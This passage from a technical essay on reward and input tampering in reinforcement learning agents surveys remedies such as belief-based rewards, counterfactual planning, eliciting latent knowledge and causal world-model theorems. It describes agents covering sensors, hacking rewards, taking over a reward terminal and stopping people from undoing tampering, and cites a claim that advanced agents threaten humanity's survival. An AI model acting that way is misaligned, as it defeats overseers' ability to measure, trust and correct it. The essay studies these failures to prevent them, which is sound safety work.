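The diamond example shows how the third and fourth assumptions work together. Let w be the probability the agent gives to the hypothesis that reward follows O rather than S. If the agent only fetches the diamond, it expects 6 under either hypothesis. Taping up the photograph and then fetching the diamond gives 9 if reward follows O, but 5 if reward follows S, because the diamond arrives one step late. The expected score for this plan is 9w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 4w, which is more than 6 whenever w is above one quarter. An agent that starts with w at one half will therefore try the photograph. It then receives a reward of 1 while the goal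 area is empty, and w rises to 0.95.

An agent in this position also has a reason to stop people from taking the photograph down. Cohen and Hutter conclude in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion depends heavily on the last two assumptions, about what the agent can do and whom it can beat. The ambiguity requires much weaker assumptions and also arises for weak agents.

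One objection is that the third assumption is false for some learners. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight but, he believes, resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be well, and he judges this by his mental model of them rather than by what he currently sees, so he would avoid anything that gave him false impressions of them. People therefore seem to acquire distant goals, and whatever gives them this bias might be reproducible in a machine. But a designer would have to know what the bias consists of to build it in, and introspection doesn't reveal that.

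Another reply is that training may not produce an agent that reasons about its reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting system need not have reward as its goal. An agent trained to fetch diamonds might just acquire a habit of fetching them. The objection also comes up in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, along with a comparison to evolution, which selected people for reproducing without making reproduction their overriding aim.

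I find Turner's objection fairly strong against a claim about every system that reinforcement learning might produce. It helps much less when designers rely on current-reward-function optimization or a path-specific objective, because those agents explicitly score predicted futures and their designers have to decide which predicted quantity to score.

An agent could also stay uncertain and plan cautiously. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as an observation about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. When the agent meets something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, it considers the objectives that would have made the written reward sensible in training and makes a risk-averse plan. The paper reports that this helps reduce side effects and reward hacking.

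A simple form of risk aversion works well in the diamond example. If the agent ranks each plan by its worst score under the two hypotheses, fetching the diamond gets 6, taping up the photograph gets 0, and doing both gets 5. The agent fetches the diamond whatever the value of w, as long as it has not ruled out S. The method still needs a model that includes S as a candidate. It can also fail when there are too many candidates. If every diamond in training came from the left side of the board, "the left side is empty" may also have predicted reward perfectly. When the next diamond is on the right and a rock is fixed in place on the left, every plan has a worst score of 0. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about risk aversion as a remedy, and also about myopia, imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning and quantilization, which picks at random from the better actions instead of taking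 the best one.

### Describing the variable in advance

A designer can try to state the agent's goal in terms of the world instead of letting the agent infer it from rewards. Arbital's *Environmental goals* calls for an agent that behaves as if it wants a hidden variable of the environment to have a certain value, and that keeps doing so as its abilities grow. The article also explains that a goal about sense data won't work, because a sufficiently advanced AI could put a television screen in front of any sensor, so no simple function of the sensor data always means success.

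Hibbard proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from it. The model's variables don't exist yet when the designer writes the utility function, so the designer can't refer to them by name. Instead, the designer includes a description of the variables the function needs, and the agent looks for whatever fits that description once it has learned the model.

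His main example has three hidden Boolean variables (variables that are either true or false), called s, r and v. The agent observes s through a sensor o and v through a sensor p, but nothing shows it r directly. The variables change by these rules:

- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.
- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and otherwise false. One time in a hundred, the result is reversed.

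The agent also has a "delusion box", a set of actions that replace both sensor readings with values it chooses. The agent's utility is 1 when another of its actions matches "the environment variable that is not observed in observation variables o or p", and 0 otherwise.

The agent can infer from its observations that a third variable exists. The two sensor readings usually run through a cycle of seven steps, but two Boolean variables have only four combined values, so they could not produce this cycle alone. The cycle also resumes at the right place after the agent has switched the delusion box on and off, so something other than the readings must store the position in the cycle. Hibbard wrote a program to check all 1,458 candidate models of the simplest suitable form. Only the true rules and a version that lists the same two inputs in the opposite order reproduced the sequence.

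The description then picks out r, and the agent has no incentive to use the delusion box. To match r, it has to know r, which it can track only by observing s and v. Blinding itself would push its guesses towards chance. In a second example, where the target is a variable the agent observes, an agent with clear sensors scores 0.875 on average and one that leaves the box on scores 0.5. The incentive to keep the sensors clear comes from randomness in the environment. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict the variable without looking, and would lose nothing by blinding itself.

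Hibbard's description has to match exactly one variable in the learned model, and he acknowledges that it might match none or several. He assumes that some algorithm does the matching but does not specify its details. For real agents, he imagines descriptions made up of text, images and recordings, such as those that would identify a particular person and that person's health.

Both failures occur if we apply his description to the diamond and the camera. Before any tampering, S and O are always equal, so the shortest model needs only one variable for both. The agent observes that variable, so nothing fits the description "the variable that is not observed". After the agent has experimented with the photograph, the model needs one variable for the diamond and another for whether the lens is covered. The camera shows neither directly, so both fit the description. If the agent picks the lens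 variable and tries to make it true, it will cover the lens as a goal in itself. Hibbard's example avoids this because his delusion box works only while the agent's current action keeps it on, so the model needs no extra variable to record the box's state.

Even when the reward node is matched correctly, the agent cannot observe the reward it is pursuing. The usual solution is to replace the hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has observed. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that this preserves expected utility but changes regret, which is the agent's shortfall compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. After the replacement, the comparison agent still knows the environment but must compute the reward as if it did not. A designer who measures regret this way may therefore miss part of what the agent loses by not knowing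 S.

### When the model changes

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea into belief-based rewards. A model-based agent usually summarizes its history in a belief state, which may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function takes this belief state as input instead of the camera image. If the agent knows it has taped up a photograph, its belief about the diamond should stay the same, and so should its reward.

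The reward function must interpret the belief state correctly, but different models may represent the same belief differently. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might represent this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that rewards a high first number would encourage state 1 under the first model and state 2 under the second. The representation can change in this way without any change in the world, if the agent tampers with its model or the model is simply trained further.

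A TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, as it may for its reward function. It could also accept a new model if it changed the reward function to match, which in the example would mean rewarding the second number instead of the first. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence later models if the reward function is fixed and the model is private, meaning that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

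This result protects the model against deliberate tampering but does not show how to interpret it. Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function can accurately determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. If it can't, the agent may seek out belief states that the reward function evaluates incorrectly. They find it somewhat reassuring that an agent with no reason to tamper with its model keeps a stable relation between states and beliefs, which makes interpretation possible at least in principle.

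But stability doesn't solve the problem of S and O, which still arises inside the model. Suppose the belief state contains two numbers, the probability that there is a diamond and the probability that the camera shows one. If a designer trains a reward function on belief states from untampered episodes, the two numbers will always have matched, and a reward function that reads the wrong one will pass every test on such episodes.

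More recently, Opryshko and colleagues avoided this step in their tomato-watering game by supplying a model that already tracked the real tomatoes.

Further training can also replace a model's concepts. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent with a goal about temperature, which is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case its goal no longer has a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since the readings remain the same under every theory, but he rejects this because they are only a proxy for the changes people want.

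His method translates the new model's states into the old model's states and scores them with the old utility function. Each new state may correspond to a mixture of old ones. To find the translation, a program also builds one in the opposite direction, then adjusts both so that translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back gives nearly the same answer as predicting the result directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. The program measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

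De Blanc tested this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the positions next to the ends with their old counterparts and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

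The diamond is a harder case for this method. Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond" and "no diamond", and assumes that the camera is always right. The new model adds a state in which the goal area is empty and a photograph of a diamond covers the lens. The method has to translate this state into the old terms. The sensor comparison favours "diamond", because that is the only old state in which the camera shows one. Its penalty is −log x, where x is the weight that the translation gives to "diamond". The penalty is zero if the translation treats the photograph as a diamond, and it grows without limit as x approaches zero. The comparison of predicted actions might favour "no diamond", but half of the criterion still favours an agent that values O.

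De Blanc presents the method as a starting point for discussion. He calls it ad hoc and says that it covers only one class of model and would take too much computation for large models. He also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change.

### Grounding the model through its sensors

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) represents an agent with two diagrams, one of a learning world and one of a planning world. The learning world is the environment in which the agent acts and collects data. The planning world is the model that the agent builds from this data and uses to choose its actions. A designer can deliberately edit the planning world so that it differs from the real one. The agent then finds the best action in the edited world and carries it out in the real one.

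One of Holtman's designs lets people send an improved reward function to the agent through an input terminal. In an accurate planning world, the agent could enter a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step, far more than it would get for making ten paperclips. Holtman redraws the arrows so that every future reward in the planning world depends on the function at the terminal now. Taking over the terminal then brings no extra reward, and the agent loses the ten paperclips it could have made instead. This is in effect TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimization, but the pair of diagrams shows more clearly that the designer has removed the arrow only from the agent's plans and that the terminal still works in the real world.

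To make this edit, the designer has to know which part of the learned model represents the terminal's signal. Holtman has the designer of the learning system supply a function that extracts predicted sensor readings from the model's states. He calls a model reasonable if these predictions approximately match the real readings for every state and action. The rest of the model can be almost a black box.

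Sensor readings give the model's states a definite meaning, but only as far as O. Holtman illustrates this with an agent that makes paperclips. A sensor counts the paperclips and sends the number to input registers in the agent's computer, and the reward function reads the predicted contents of those registers. He describes the result as an "input register value optimizer". If the model is accurate enough, the agent can consider making paperclips, altering the sensor, or altering its own computer to put higher numbers directly in the registers.

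Similarly, the agent is indifferent to the terminal's future signal, but the terminal's atoms belong to another part of the model. The agent could therefore take the terminal apart for scrap metal to make paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent an easier source of metal.

Holtman's other protections leave the agent with an interest in its registers but make sure it gains nothing by tampering. The designer can cap the reward at each step so that a false reading never earns more than good work. Burglar alarms around the sensor and the computer can also add a penalty whenever something enters. Holtman proposes a penalty of 200B, where B is the most the agent could ever gain by tampering. An intruder with a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection would still lose 2B on average, twice the most it could gain. In the diamond example B is at most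 10, so the penalty would be 2,000 and the expected loss 20.

These calculations use the model's prediction of whether the alarm, itself another sensor, will go off. Holtman also considers models that a designer can read as a list of physical objects and their positions. A penalty could then apply to any unexpected object near the camera, whatever the alarms showed. Even then, he warns, some combination of sensor inputs might cause the learning system to get the objects' positions wrong.

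Holtman finds the same ambiguity at the other end of the diagram, in the action node. A detailed model may include the agent's own computer. It might then predict the movements of a robot arm from the simulated computer and ignore the action that the planner is trying out. Such a model can fit all past data perfectly, because the simulated computer sent the same commands as the real one. Random exploration helps, together with a preference for compact models, because the designer's program can choose actions that the simulated computer would not have chosen. The program can't randomize S in the same way, because it can't set S to a known value without some way of checking what S is.

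### Asking the model

A designer might instead train a second system to answer questions about what the model represents. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe the problem of training such a system in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center. In their main example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the cameras will show, and a "reporter" reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

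The designer trains the reporter on cases in which people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do well on these cases. A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond, which is S in the example. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the footage, which is a judgement based on O. Both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so the designer cannot tell from success in training which one they have.

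Favouring simpler reporters might select the translator over the human simulator if the predictor's concept of a diamond resembles ours, because the translation would then be short. But if the predictor represents the vault in unfamiliar terms, the translation could become longer than a simulation of a person. The preference for simplicity would then select the human simulator in just the cases where people most need help understanding the model.

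The designer could also get better answers by using more sensors, experts or other AI systems. This would rule out a reporter that simulates a poorly informed person, but a reporter that simulates the better-informed experts would fit the new answers too. Entering a reward of 0 by hand for the taped photograph had the same limitation, since it ruled out the camera as the source of reward but left the register. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, and they construct a counterexample to each strategy they consider. The counterexamples show that the strategies can fail, but not how often one would fail on an ordinary network, where the translation may well be simple.

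With a reliable direct translator, a designer could ask whether the lens is covered in an imagined future and reject plans that cover it, without having to find one variable that represents the lens.

### Concepts with no counterpart

In the cases so far, S existed somewhere in the model, even if nobody could find it. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) concerns cases in which S may not exist there at all. He argues that people's values depend on variables in their own models of the world. For example, someone cares about a friend's happiness or a forest's health as they understand it, not about a particular arrangement of atoms. An AI's model might predict the world well without containing those variables, and they might not correspond neatly to anything in the world either.

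Suppose the owner of the diamond wants to keep the stone her grandmother wore, and a thief replaces it with a copy that no instrument can distinguish from the original. S should now be 0. But keeping track of which stone is which doesn't improve a model's predictions, because no future observation depends on it. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about belief states, which need to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal it. If the model doesn't represent the stone's identity, no translator can recover it from the model. The designer would have to change what the model learns, for example by training it to predict records of who had access to the vault, and even that would help only if the theft left some trace.

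Delicate variables are especially likely to cause such trouble. A reward register is easier to find because it has a known physical address and definite contents. An engineer can write a number into it, see which parts of the learned model respond, and repeat the test as often as necessary. Everitt and colleagues note that an implemented reward function takes a string of bits as input, so anyone can query it at will. The relation between the facts and a sensor reading is harder to query because its input is a state of the world.

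Nobody can set a person's preference directly and then check which part of the model responds. A recommender's model might contain one variable that predicts what a user clicks, one that predicts what the user says they like, and one that predicts what they would choose after some thought. The three may agree closely for users whom nobody has manipulated, and each could arguably be called the user's preference. If the designer marks the predicted clicks as delicate, the score may give the recommender nothing to optimize, as when the agent held O fixed. If the designer marks only the stated likes, the recommender can still raise its score by changing the user in ways that the user doesn't report.

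Someone can eventually walk over to the goal area and look for the diamond. But checking a user's preference requires asking the user, and the recommender may already have influenced the answer.

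## Whether trained agents learn the causal structure the guarantees need

Finding the right variable in a learned model helps little if the model's causal arrows are wrong, because the designer's edits protect only against paths the model represents correctly. Several theorems show that an agent that performs well enough must have learned something close to the true causal structure. How useful these theorems are to a designer depends on what the agent must do well.

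### Low regret under many shifts

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision to maximize one utility. Its environment is a set of variables connected by a causal graph, and the set includes every common cause of its members. The agent may observe only some of these variables.

The agent then faces distribution shifts, which are changes in how the environment produces its data. A shift can fix a variable at some value, or change its values by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as swapping true and false. A shift can also be a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred but is not retrained. Its regret is the expected utility of the best policy in the shifted environment minus that of its own policy. A regret bound of δ means that this difference is at most δ under every shift.

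If the regret is always zero, the agent's choices determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average. If the regret can be as high as some small positive δ, the choices determine an approximate model, and the worst error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

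### Reading the graph from the agent's choices

The proof recovers the model by finding where the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose an agent decides whether to fit snow chains to a car. Fitting them gives a utility of 0.4 on any road. Driving without them gives 1 on a clear road and 0 on an icy one. An observer knows these utilities and wants to find out whether frost causes ice, but sees only the agent's choices.

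The observer sets up a mixed shift. With probability q there is a frost, and the road freezes or not as it normally would. Otherwise, a crew keeps the road clear. If frost produces ice with probability p, driving without chains has an expected utility of 1 − qp. This falls below 0.4, the expected utility of driving with chains, when q exceeds 0.6/p. So if an optimal agent starts fitting chains at q = 0.75, the observer can infer that p is 0.8.

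A similar test on frost-free nights, with a crew that ices the road instead of clearing it, might give a probability of 0.1. Frost therefore raises the chance of ice, and the graph needs an arrow from frost to ice. The full proof works backwards from the utility in this way, recovering the mechanisms of the utility's direct causes, then of their causes, and so on.

Regret makes the switching point less precise. With δ = 0.04, the agent could switch anywhere between q = 0.70 and q = 0.80, so the observer can conclude only that p lies between about 0.75 and 0.86. Halving δ narrows the range for p to between 0.77 and 0.83.

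If frost raised the chance of ice only from 78 to 80 per cent, the observer could not tell whether frost had any effect. Richens and Everitt's procedure leaves out such arrows, so the recovered graph contains no false arrows but may lack weak real ones. This is the wrong bias for a proof about tampering, which relies on arrows being absent. Keeping every arrow that the agent's choices fail to rule out would avoid this bias, but the diagram would then exclude almost no incentives, because no positive regret bound rules out a sufficiently weak arrow.

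Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables. Even when the agents had fairly high regret, the procedure recovered the causal structure much more accurately than random guessing did.

### Which paths the theorem covers

The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not influence any environment variable that affects the utility. The choice of snow chains meets this condition because chains don't change the weather. Tampering violates it by definition, since the agent gains by changing something that affects its reward. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

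The observer also starts with a list of the variables and knows which of them the utility depends on. The theorem therefore recovers the arrows between variables already named, and it can't locate the reward node. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise notes that the theorem takes the utility as given and recovers the model. It adds that the recovery procedure needs unlimited exact queries to the agent, and lists as an open problem how the procedure degrades when the observer has only samples.

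Whether the agent must understand part of the reward process depends on the utility. Suppose an agent looks at a camera image and reports whether a diamond is in a vault, and its utility is 1 if the report is correct. The causes of the image are upstream of the utility because they affect the report. An agent that reports as well as possible even after someone covers the lens must therefore know how the lens affects the image, which is encouraging for designers who want to protect the lens.

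But suppose a register stores the agent's score after each report. Variables that affect only the register don't affect whether the agent is right, so the agent could have zero regret and a completely false model of the register. If the utility were the number in the register, those variables would affect it. But the agent's report would then affect its utility through the register, which the theorem's main assumption forbids.

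The regret bound must also hold under shifts to every environment variable. If the lens was clear throughout training and testing, the agent's good performance is no evidence that it would perform well with the lens covered. The designer could test the agent with a covered lens, but only after thinking of that tampering route. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts have still learned part of the causal structure, but that part may not include the tampering routes.

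### General agents and rare transitions

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that actions don't affect the environment and replaces the many shifts with many goals. The agent fully observes an environment with finitely many states and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with a probability at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

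To find the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, an observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. Over a fixed number of attempts, the transition must occur either at most k times or more than k times, and the agent's first action commits it to one of these. As k increases, a competent agent switches from the second alternative to the first near the number of successes it should expect. The observer can use the switching point to estimate P with an error of at most:

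√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound is about 0.075. With P = 0.001 it is about 0.005, which is five times the probability, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible and stay within the bound. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn rare transitions. A tampering move that works once in a thousand attempts could therefore be missing from a model that satisfies the theorem's bound.

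Their experiment used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals and so violated the theorem's premise, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. However, the average error can be low even when the model is badly wrong about a single route. Each environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. If the agent is certain that an action taken in state A leads to state B when it always leads to state C, two of those probabilities are wrong by 1, which adds only 0.001 to the average error.

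An agent can also learn to achieve many goals without learning every arrow. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing the causal relation between two variables that change in the same time step. The barging game depended on such a relation, between the person's position and "way clear". An agent could achieve every goal in that game and still have the wrong arrow that leads a path-specific planner to push someone into the river. Shifts would reveal the mistake, because they could move the person by other means. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

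Less general agents may learn less about their environment. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent optimal only for immediate goals need not have learned anything about the transition probabilities. Decoupled approval's guarantee can still hold for such an agent, because it doesn't refer to the agent's model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that policies optimal for a single reward function contain only partial information about the environment.

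Richens and colleagues also show that their procedure can recover an agent's own model, even if that model is wrong, as long as the agent acts almost optimally according to it. A designer could then compare the agent's model with the diagram one transition at a time, but only for the states and transitions the designer had thought to describe.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that agents can't meet a single performance standard for all goals. They prove this for deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the goal. If such a policy is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it does worse on some sufficiently deep goal. They also point out that an agent can often succeed with a completely wrong model of the parts of the world it doesn't rely on.

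They instead certify individual transitions, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on one transition probability. With n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, their error bound is about 0.037, half the earlier figure. This suits a designer who cares about a few critical transitions. But the certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, and it issues a certificate only if this value falls in the range implied by the agent's choices. It can therefore certify only those tampering routes that the designer already knows about.

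*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the assumptions in another direction, allowing the agent to act randomly and requiring low regret only on average over a set of prediction tasks. The results also cover agents that don't observe the full state. Such an agent must remember the difference between two histories if they lead to clearly different results on the tests it faces. Suppose someone tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera, and the diamond is then either stolen or left in place. The agent has to keep track of which happened if it is tested on what people find when they open the vault, but not if it is tested only on future camera images, which are the same in both cases. More generally, Nayebi notes that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

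Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, reaches a similar conclusion. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, an agent that does well enough on goals about the true states must know the transition probabilities, although it may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concern observations instead, the agent need not know the underlying world at all. Rewarding an agent according to its sensors is much like giving it goals of this second kind. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions one could still recover from an agent with such goals.

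Nayebi also proves that even exact knowledge of every action's effects does not generally determine the counterfactuals that path-specific objectives need. An agent could therefore perfectly predict both audiences in the earlier news-and-sport example and still not know which path-specific answer to use.

### Recovering variables nobody has named

All these theorems assume that the world has already been divided into states or variables. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover those variables from raw data such as images. Ordinary training doesn't seem to do this reliably. According to *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026), the internal variables of predictive world models are often entangled and only weakly aligned with the underlying causes.

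More data may not help, as a small example shows. Suppose two independent hidden quantities follow the same bell curve, and the sensors record two different weighted sums of them. We can replace the hidden quantities with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The new quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and adjusting the weights can keep the sensor readings exactly the same, so no amount of passive data can distinguish the two descriptions. If the original quantities were the state of a vault and a fault in its camera, a learned model might instead contain their scaled sum and difference. A designer who wanted to hold the camera fault fixed would then have no single variable that represents it.

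Interventions can distinguish between the two descriptions. If someone changes only the camera fault, one variable changes in the original description, but both change in the blended one. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2023) prove that when the hidden variables affect each other and the sensors linearly, one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover the model. If any variable lacks an intervention, more than one model fits the data equally well.

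Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, drop the assumption of linearity. They show that two different interventions on each variable are enough if each one cuts the variable off from its usual causes. Nobody needs to know in advance which variable an intervention affects.

The linear result means that a dataset in which nobody interfered with the camera lacks one of the necessary interventions. The data then leave the variable most relevant to tampering ambiguous.

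Some ambiguity remains even with all the interventions. In the linear case, the method can't determine the order or scale of the variables. In the general case, it can't distinguish a variable from any reversible recoding of its values. The method might therefore find two variables and an arrow from the first to the second, but not show that the first is the diamond and the second is the camera image. Someone still has to label the variables, though this should take far fewer examples than learning them from scratch.

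Researchers have also studied when two models must use the same concepts. *Math for AI safety* points to Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents, which gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two equally predictive models must translate into each other. Nayebi proves a related result for two agents whose regret approaches zero. If neither agent makes unnecessary distinctions, both must make the same decision-relevant distinctions, up to a reversible recoding. Either result would help a designer if its conditions cover the designer's own concept. They presumably would not cover the identity of a grandmother's diamond, because it affects no future observation.

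### State and measurement inside a network

Experiments have found recognizable representations of the state of the world inside trained networks. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represented the positions of the pieces internally. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in training.

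This is good evidence that a network can learn a variable and use it in the right causal role. It is little evidence about tampering, because the moves in an Othello game determine the board exactly, so there is no faulty measurement for the network to confuse with the true position. Richens and colleagues caution that researchers in such experiments often choose the states in advance and train a second program to find them, which can make it unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or in the second program.

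Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested the harder case in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether some outcome occurred. A language model learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to separate the examples in which every measurement is positive because the outcome occurred from those in which tampering made them all positive. Because the measurements are the same in both groups, a successful method has to use something else, such as a difference in how the network arrives at the same prediction.

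Some of the techniques that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none reached the best possible performance. This partial success suggests that networks trained only to predict measurements can contain usable information about the true outcome. It is weaker evidence about an agent that has never encountered tampering, because the benchmark's training data include tampered examples.

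World models written as computer programs avoid part of this search. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that learns unfamiliar games by writing one Python program to predict the next state and another to predict the reward. The system raised the score of the language model Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent, and completed 20 of the 25 games. An engineer can read the reward program to find out what such a system treats as reward.

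But the system checks both programs only against the states and rewards it has recorded. A reward program that refers to a sensor instead of the true state passes this check if the two have always agreed. A program that omits a tampering route also passes if the agent has never tried that route. OPINE-World partly compensates by seeking out actions whose effects it has rarely seen or can't yet explain, and its score fell by about 20 percentage points without the component that tracks this uncertainty. Trying every switch is safe in a game, but if one of the switches controlled the agent's own reward, the agent would complete its causal model by tampering.

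## How much harm an omitted path can do

A designer can overlook a switch, much as an agent can fail to try one, so any causal diagram of a complicated system will probably still contain errors. Some of these errors make a proof inapplicable, while others only distort the numbers that people or agents calculate with the diagram.

### Four kinds of error

A diagram can omit an arrow, omit a common cause of two variables, draw an arrow backwards, or merge two variables into one.

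A proof of "no incentive" fails if the causal model omits an arrow that completes a directed path from the agent's action through the protected variable to the reward. Omitting the machine that reads the reward tiles was an error of this kind. The proof still holds if the omitted arrow completes no such path, such as an arrow from the reward parameters to a log file that nobody reads.

Omitting a common cause usually doesn't invalidate the proof either. Suppose that on public holidays people read extreme posts more often and click more on everything. A recommender that learns from old records will overestimate how many clicks extreme posts produce, so it may show more of them. But the recommender can't change when holidays fall, so the missing variable doesn't add a path from its action to anything. The exception is a proof that assumes two variables are independent. Decoupled approval, for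 example, requires the action and the query to be drawn independently. If a bug gives both draws the same random seed, the agent will always ask about the action it is taking, and the corruption will no longer cancel.

A reversed arrow omits a true arrow and adds a false one, so it can void a proof and cause a false alarm at once. Suppose a designer believes that strong opinions make people spend more time online, when in fact time online strengthens their opinions. The designer's diagram then lacks the path by which a recommender that affects time online also affects opinions. Observational data on the two variables may fit either direction equally well. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* makes a similar point with two diagrams of one situation. Both are acceptable under an older, weaker notion of causality, but only the diagram with the full causal structure gets the incentives right. Rovai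 (2026) tested his own program for checking AI agents' actions against a causal graph and found that a single wrong arrow was enough to produce harmful approvals, though his preprint, *Who Verifies the Graph?*, does not concern reward tampering.

Merging two variables does not hide any path, because every path through either variable becomes a path through the merged one. If the merged variable has no path to the reward, neither part has one. But a designer usually wants to protect one part and leave the other free, as with the reward parameters and the rocks. After the merger, the designer has to protect both or neither.

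| Error | Does the proof still apply? | Are estimates still right? |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted arrow | Not if it completes a path from the action through the protected variable to the reward | Often biased |
| Omitted common cause | Yes, unless the proof assumes independence | Often biased |
| Reversed arrow | Not if the true direction completes such a path | Often biased |
| Two variables merged | Yes, but it cannot protect one part alone | Ambiguous if the two parts have different effects |

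### A bound on lost task value

When an omitted arrow does void a proof, the damage to the task itself has a simple limit. For any policy π, write the objective as built as

J(π) = T(π) + L(π)

The task value T is the score the policy would get if the diagram were right, and the leak L is the extra score it gets through the omitted path. L includes only contributions to the score that the agent actually maximizes. If the agent plans with a model that lacks the path, L is zero until further training adds the path to the model.

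Suppose the leak is never larger than ε in size, whether positive or negative. Let π* be the policy with the highest task value and π̂ the one the agent chooses because it has the highest J. Then:

T(π̂) = J(π̂) − L(π̂)

≥ J(π*) − L(π̂)

= T(π*) + L(π*) − L(π̂)

≥ T(π*) − 2ε

The second line holds because the agent preferred π̂ to π*. The last line covers the worst case, in which the leak adds ε for the chosen policy and subtracts ε for the best one. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε of task value, however capable it is.

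Only the difference between the two leaks matters, so a leak that adds the same amount to every policy does no harm. If the leak can add to the score but never subtract from it, the loss is at most ε. But ε has to cover the agent's whole planning period. A leak of 0.01 per step can add up to 10 over 1,000 steps. A cap on reward, like the one Holtman proposes, limits the leak, but the limit may be as high as all the reward the agent could earn without tampering.

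### Why the bound does not protect a delicate variable

Harm to a delicate variable does not appear in T, so a limit on the loss of T puts no limit on that harm.

Suppose the best harmless plan has a task value of 10 and a harmful plan has 9.99. Any leak that favours the harmful plan by more than 0.01 will make the agent choose it. The agent then loses only 0.01 of task value, well within the bound, but the harm can be arbitrarily large. A leak ten times smaller could cause the same harm if the two plans' task values were ten times closer.

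The designs discussed so far often create near-ties like this. Under a path-specific objective, plans that differ only in their effect on the delicate variable get exactly the same score. In the barging game, a one per cent probability on the wrong arrow added only 0.09 to the score for barging, but that was enough to break the tie, and the agent lost nothing under the intended scoring.

A margin in task value between harmless and harmful plans would help. If every harmful plan had a task value at least g below that of the best harmless plan, the agent could not choose a harmful one as long as 2ε was less than g. A designer could create some margin by slightly penalizing any departure from a default, which does not require ranking outcomes. However, the penalty would also discourage harmless initiative, and the designer would still need to know roughly how large the leak could be.

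### A sudden switch

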